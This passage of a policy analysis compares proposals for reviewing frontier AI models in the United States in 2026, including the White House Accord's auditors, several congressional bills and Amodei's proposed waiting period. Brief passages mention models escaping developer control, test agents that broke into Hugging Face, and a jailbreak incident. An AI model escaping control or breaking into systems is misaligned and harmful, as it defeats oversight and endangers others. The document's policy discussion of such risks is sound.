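Customers would risk less by suing, but their case would be weaker. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users alleged that officials had pressed platforms to remove their posts. The Supreme Court held that the users lacked standing because they could not show that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals. A firm left out of the GPT-5.6 preview would face the same difficulty, since OpenAI might have left it out anyway.

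The lack of lawsuits is therefore poor evidence that developers consider the arrangement lawful or fair. It is also poor evidence of coercion, because a company content with the review would not sue either.

### The case for voluntary review

Defenders of the arrangement can point to its speed. Officials had a framework two months after Trump signed the order, while federal rules have typically taken more than two years from first notice to completion. A compulsory review would need a statute, and Altman told Axios in September that Congress had not passed even the "basic framework" he had expected in 2023. A voluntary process can also change within weeks if testers discover a new kind of danger.

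Secrecy also has a sound basis, at least for the tests. Publishing a cyber benchmark would show hostile governments what American agencies look for, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. Neither reason justifies withholding the length of a review, the offices involved or the way to contest a decision. The official who defended the secrecy to Axios said only that the government need not "broadcast" unclassified documents to everyone, and did not claim that the framework was classified.

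A developer that consents to a review will share information that it might fight to protect from a compulsory one, including versions of a model without safeguards. Frazier and Rozenshtein, writing before the order against Anthropic, accepted that even a 90-day voluntary review would delay participants and let officials favour some partners over others. They still thought it worthwhile, arguing that without a settled process the government would get access through informal channels anyway, and would improvise something harsher after a serious attack.

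Their prediction about back channels was largely accurate, since the GPT-5.6 restrictions came from phone calls and meetings before any framework existed. Sacks feared that a voluntary review would become a licence requirement, and he has also been partly right. Ropes & Gray expected this to happen through informal pressure on companies that stayed out after their peers had joined, but the government's use of its export powers probably contributed more.

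Consent is thus the weakest part of the defence. It was convincing in May, when a developer that declined a review could expect only disapproval. After 12 June, a developer had to consider that its model might be taken off the market. The government could largely restore the argument from consent by publishing the grounds on which it would use its export powers against a model and promising not to use them merely because a developer had declined a review.

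### Private auditors under the White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI, which the White House later listed under SpaceX. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, was not among them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the text provides for four layers of control:

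- technical controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including whether it breaks into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them independently;
- a committee of independent board members that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) interprets it as a move in the opposite direction from the June order, which had involved government officials in examining models. The two can coexist, since a company can submit a model to the government and also have its controls audited.

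On 3 December officials met the signatories and announced dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported:

| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

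An auditor has some advantages over a government reviewer. It can watch a company's controls throughout training, when many of the 2026 incidents happened, and not just in the 30 days before a launch. It has no power over exports, so a company can argue with it without fearing export restrictions on its product. It can also hire specialists at salaries a federal agency cannot match.

Under the accord, each company chooses its own auditor. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so six auditors could apply six different standards. The auditors judge whether a company's controls work, not whether a particular model is safe enough to release. Because an auditor is a private contractor, courts cannot review its conclusions as agency action under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the public has no right to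 its files under freedom of information law. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own board, even if it finds a serious fault a week before a launch.

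## Bills for mandatory federal review

Auditors under the White House Accord will report to company boards and cannot stop a release. Several proposals in Congress would give an agency, a judge or a new cabinet department the power to stop one. Congress had enacted none of them by early December 2026, so predictions about them must rely on their wording and on how similar rules have worked elsewhere. The Senate negotiators and Anthropic have not published their drafts, so details of both come from press reports and a law firm's summary.

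### What the proposals would require

The Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the oldest of the bills, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, on 29 September 2025. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for advanced AI systems. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model parameters on request. Nobody could deploy an advanced system without meeting these duties, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day. Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements. The programme would expire after seven years.

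The bill's ban on deployment depends on whether a developer takes part in the programme, not on whether its model passes the tests. The department must give each developer a report on the risks it finds, but the secretary has no explicit power to refuse a model that does badly. The bill also sets no deadline for the tests, so a developer might not know when it has cooperated enough to release its model.

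The American AI Security Act is closer to a conventional licence. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk, the Commerce Department would write the rules and the NSA would examine models for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would submit a model before its first release and again after "substantial modifications". The NSA would have 30 days to review it, which could be extended by another 30. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model without doing so if the government missed its deadline.

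In September, Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. Under the bill, the government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the senators were also debating whether the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps. They had not agreed on who would run the safety tests or how much power the government would have.

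Anthropic drafted its own bill and shared it with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the draft would allow a model to be blocked only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. Outside evaluators would review developers regularly and report any imminent risk of this kind to the department within 72 hours.

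Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House in July. The bill relies mainly on private assessors that the Commerce Department would license. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to retain an assessor for continuing assessment, according to amuse, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

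The strictest proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could overthrow the government. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new regulator had rules and a review process in place. According to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, a Department of Artificial Intelligence would then issue permits for work on "advanced" AI, a term its secretary could define and adjust. The worst offenders could go to prison for 20 years.

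### Amodei's waiting period

Anthropic's chief executive proposed a different kind of delay on 30 November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to the Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic itself has adopted a wait of 14 days.

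The wait would apply to using a model to build its successor, not to releasing it publicly. A developer that finished a model on 1 March could sell it that day but could not use it to build a successor until 30 April under a 60-day rule, or 30 May under a 90-day rule. A qualified agency could extend the period, and safety work would be exempt, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

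Amodei's separate proposal for mandatory testing is the one that would affect releases. Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk. This power would be much broader than the one in Anthropic's draft bill and closer to the company's position in June. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that the company then wanted governments to be able to block models with a "significant risk of catastrophic harm".

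### The designs compared

| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Time limit | If nobody decides | How to challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Training of an advanced system | Energy Department | None | Barred unless the developer has taken part | No procedure in the bill |
| American AI Security Act | Models that Commerce defines, and substantial modifications | NSA | 30 days, plus 30 | Release allowed | None reported |
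| Senate negotiators' draft | Most advanced capabilities | Federal government | None reported | Release apparently allowed | Federal court |
| Anthropic's draft | Models from the largest developers | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | 72 hours for evaluators' reports | Release allowed | Judge hears the case before any block |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer's size | Private assessors, or Commerce in an emergency | None reported | Release apparently allowed | Administrative review, then limited court review |
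| Ban Superintelligence Act | "Advanced" AI, as the new department defines it | Secretary of the new department | None reported | Barred without a permit | None reported |
| Amodei's waiting period | A much more capable frontier model | Set by law, with an agency able to extend it | 60 to 90 days | Use in building successors allowed | None given |

### One model under three bills

Suppose a developer submits a new model on 1 March 2027 and each bill is in force. The time limits below come from the bills, and the other dates are invented.

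Under the American AI Security Act, the model's path would depend on whether the NSA finished its work:

| Date in 2027 | If the NSA objects | If the NSA misses its deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The developer gives the NSA access | The developer gives the NSA access |
| 31 March | The first 30 days end, and the government extends the review | The first 30 days end, and the government extends the review |
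| 20 April | The NSA recommends stronger safeguards against hacking | Testing continues |
| 30 April | The developer is still building the safeguards | The extension ends without a result |
| 1 May | The model stays off the market | The developer releases the model |
| 11 May | The safeguards are ready, and the developer releases the model | The model is already on sale |

The 11 May release date holds only if the new safeguards do not count as a substantial modification. If they do, the NSA could begin another review lasting until 10 June, or 10 July with an extension. The agency could then prolong a review by recommending changes, much as Frances Kelsey prolonged the thalidomide review. Commerce could prevent this with a rule that limits the NSA to checking whether the developer made the changes.

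Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the developer would hand over its material on 1 March, and the Energy Department would have no deadline. If the department reported on 30 April that the model was dangerous, the developer could apparently still release it on 1 May, because the bill requires participation but not approval. The department could come closest to refusing a release by finding that the developer had not cooperated, perhaps because it withheld some training data. If the developer released the model on 1 May anyway and handed over the data on 31 May, it would owe at least $30 million for the 30 days. A frontier model that earned $180 million in its first month, like the hypothetical one in the calculation about Anthropic's settlement, would still be profitable after that fine. However, the bill sets no maximum fine, so a court could impose a much larger one.

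Under Anthropic's draft, a developer would not need approval to release a model. Suppose it plans to launch on 15 March, and on 9 March an outside evaluator concludes that the model could soon enable a cyberattack costing more than $1 billion. The evaluator would have to tell Commerce by 12 March. The department could then go to court, but unless a judge halted the model before 15 March, the developer could launch on schedule. If the evaluator reported three days late, Commerce would have to seek an order against a model already in use.

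### Which disputes would reach a court

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give developers few refusals to challenge. They would be more likely to contest the Energy Department's demands, especially for a copy of the model's parameters, which are among a company's most valuable secrets. A developer could sue over an excessive demand, but it would risk a daily fine if it released the model while the suit was pending. Negotiating a narrower request would usually be safer, and the bill has no criteria that outsiders could use to judge the result.

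Under the American AI Security Act, developers and the NSA would bargain mainly over the NSA's recommendations. A developer could offer a modest safeguard and wait for the deadline, knowing it could release its model if the NSA had not responded by then. The NSA could protect itself by issuing broad recommendations on the last day, even if its tests were unfinished. Drug approvals bunch up before deadlines for a related reason. A developer that rejected the NSA's terms could sue once the government had made a final decision, but much of the evidence would probably be classified.

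The Senate draft would let the government block a model and leave the company to sue. Courts could then publicly define, case by case, what makes a model unsafe. But many developers would probably settle before a ruling, as Anthropic did over the June export order. Demands for proof of "reasonable steps" would also begin as private correspondence, most of which might stay private.

Anthropic's draft reverses the burden by making the government sue to block a model. That would satisfy the strictest safeguard in *Freedman v. Maryland*, the film censorship case, and a judge would have to rule on any block. But the draft's threshold is so high that an official who thought a model could cause $200 million in damage would have no power under it to stop the model, and might simply telephone the company. The draft could therefore leave officials to handle most disputes informally and send only the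 gravest to court.

If the draft had been law in June 2026, Commerce would probably have had to convince a judge that the Fable 5 jailbreak threatened mass casualties or a billion dollars in damage. No published evidence showed a danger that large. The draft would have protected the company well in its own dispute, which is a reason to read it as an interested party's proposal. It would also have spared customers the 18-day shutdown.

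A permit system like the one in the Ban Superintelligence Act would produce formal refusals, which courts are used to reviewing. The first lawsuits would probably challenge the definition of "advanced" AI before anyone had applied for a permit, much as laboratories challenged the FDA's attempt to extend its device rules to their tests. Because the secretary could change the definition, developers would also have more reason to lobby over it.

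Disputes under the FRONTIER Act might start with a private assessor, and a developer unhappy with its assessor could look for a more lenient one. The bill has rules on assessors' conflicts of interest, but these cannot remove the commercial pressure on assessors, who are paid by a few very large customers. The bill limits judicial review of provisional emergency orders but preserves constitutional claims.

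### Releases that the bills would miss

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill expressly covers open-source releases, so American developers could not avoid it by publishing their parameters, as they apparently can under the current voluntary framework. By contrast, a court order under Anthropic's draft would be of little use once people had downloaded the parameters.

Foreign models are harder to cover. The Hawley–Blumenthal ban applies to any person who deploys an advanced system in American commerce, but a Chinese company with no American business could publish a model's parameters abroad and ignore the fines. Gottheimer's separate bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, but private companies could still use those models. Strict review of American models might make unreviewed Chinese ones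 more attractive to customers who want new abilities sooner.

Most of the bills focus on release, although the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July came from a developer's own tests. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer", so its ban would not cover a model used only inside the company. The duty to take part in testing starts earlier, because a company becomes a covered developer once it takes steps to begin a training run. The American AI Security Act also ties its review to deployment. The FRONTIER Act does better on this point because its assessors would consider internal use.

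Amodei's waiting period is aimed at internal use, but it would be hard to enforce. A company could describe work on a successor as safety research, or avoid the wait by releasing a series of models, each only slightly better than the last. His proposal to put outside evaluators inside each company would help, because they could see what staff were doing with a new model.

Small updates raise a similar problem under the American AI Security Act. If "substantial" means a large gain in one step, a developer can split the gain across several updates. Commerce could prevent this by measuring the total change since the last review, but the NSA would then receive more submissions. Anthropic's June framework, which its draft develops, would cover only developers of very large models that earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A smaller company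 could therefore release an equally dangerous model without being covered.

### Whether review would favour large companies

Critics of mandatory review fear that it would protect the companies already at the frontier. A large developer can pay its staff while a model waits for approval, but a new company may run out of money. The newsletter writer amuse compares a shortage of assessors to a city in which only three firms may inspect bridges and every appointment takes nine months. The shortage would keep out competitors without a formal ban. The writer also notes that OpenAI's lobbyists have backed provisions of the FRONTIER Act.

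Supporters can answer that most start-ups would never reach the size limits. The FRONTIER Act reserves its continuing assessments for very large developers and would have the Government Accountability Office, a congressional watchdog, check the assessor market every year for barriers to entry. This answer is good for small firms but weaker for a well-funded challenger close to the limit, which might slow its growth to stay below it, and for bills that base coverage only on a model's abilities.

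Large companies have more direct influence because they can affect the text of the bills. Anthropic's objections helped put the Senate negotiations on hold in the summer, according to a Punchbowl report relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*. The company wanted public disclosure of risks and opposed giving Commerce a continuing injunction power. The report relies on anonymous sources, but the objection to the injunction power is consistent with Anthropic's own later draft, which required the department to go to a judge for each model.

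Developers also stand to gain from preemption, in which a federal law overrides state ones. The Senate draft, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would all preempt state law to some extent, so a weak federal law could remove stronger duties in New York or California. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* opposed preemption unless the federal law was at least as strong as the company's own framework. Amodei went further in November and wrote that states should be free to set stricter rules in most areas.

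### Delay and competition with China

President Trump and other opponents of regulation worry that slowing American companies would let China catch up. Amodei says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A full 60-day review would equal a sixth to a third of that lead.

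A review before release delays sales more than research. The developer can work on its next model while officials test the last one, so the delays from successive reviews need not add up. The developer would lose revenue and what it learns from customers, which could slow later work. Amodei's waiting period would reduce the lead more per day, because it stops the developer from using its best model to make the next one. Gottheimer presents his shorter review as a way to "win the race the right way", in a statement quoted in New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*.

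Another reply is to slow China too. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* identifies two versions of this in Amodei's September essay. The first would restrict China's access to chips, crack down on the copying of American models and tighten security at American laboratories. The second is an agreement that would require both countries to test models before release. The two could conflict, since China has less reason to cooperate with a country that is trying to hold it back, although the United States could also offer to ease the restrictions in exchange for an agreement. Neither is needed to justify a 30-day review, because the delay is short compared with even a six-month lead.

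### Whether the government could do the work

The American AI Security Act's deadline protects developers only if they trust the reviewer to be fair, and the reviewer needs enough staff for the deadline to protect the public. At the pace Neil Chilson described in May, developers would submit about 24 models a year. If the NSA had the staff to complete only 18 reviews a year, six models would reach the public unreviewed, and the law would treat them the same as models that passed. Substantial modifications would add to the reviewer's workload.

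The NSA could say early which models it intends to examine closely and clear the others for release at once. Developers of low-risk models would then not have to wait out a review period the agency never meant to use. None of the reported provisions requires this.

Money alone would not solve the problem, because the tests are immature. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI proposal for specifying preemption in far more detail than measurement methods, thresholds and assessors. Most of what such a system needs does not yet exist. Nat Purser, whose organisation supports compulsory audits, told the Associated Press (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026) that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful and their behaviour harder to explain.

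Gottheimer would assign the reviews to the NSA because private testers lack the capacity and security clearances. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors would instead build up a private market of assessors. The NSA is the stronger choice for assessing cyberattack risks because it has secret knowledge of what attackers can do. It has less obvious expertise in biology or in whether a model might evade its developer's control, so a bill covering those dangers would need to involve other agencies.

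Some critics think even a well-staffed review would change little. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that the major laboratories already test their models and doubts that compulsory tests would have consequences. He also argues that companies could game risk reports, and accuses Anthropic of writing one safety document for California's law while keeping another for its real policy. The American AI Security Act partly meets this criticism because it would require developers to act on the NSA's findings, whereas a bad test result under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would not block a release. Casar rejects Amodei's approach and wants a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

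### The bills after the November elections

Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate talks had stalled by 29 September and that it was unclear whether the negotiators could introduce a bill before the election. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day its sponsors introduced it, and LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* lists no later action. The American AI Security Act is before the House Energy and Commerce and Intelligence committees. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

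Democrats will control the new Congress, with at least 259 seats to the Republicans' 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That makes hearings and committee votes on mandatory review much more likely. But most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. Overriding a veto with every member voting would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate.

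Trump may well veto a mandatory review bill. In September he dismissed calls by AI executives for a slowdown. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan interest in frontier safety but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government. The Ban Superintelligence Act has less chance than a bill with Republican sponsors and a short deadline, such as Gottheimer and Lawler's, because Trump calls the danger of an AI takeover a "hoax".

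Democrats have not settled on one bill either. In October the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee presented her own framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Senator John Hickenlooper wants a special committee on AI, but some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against one in their chamber because they would lose control of the subject. Chuck Schumer, whom Senate Democrats re-elected as their leader on 1 December, has not taken a position on Hickenlooper's proposal but has promised an AI agenda for January. Cruz, whose party will be in the minority, said he hoped the two parties could still agree on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*.
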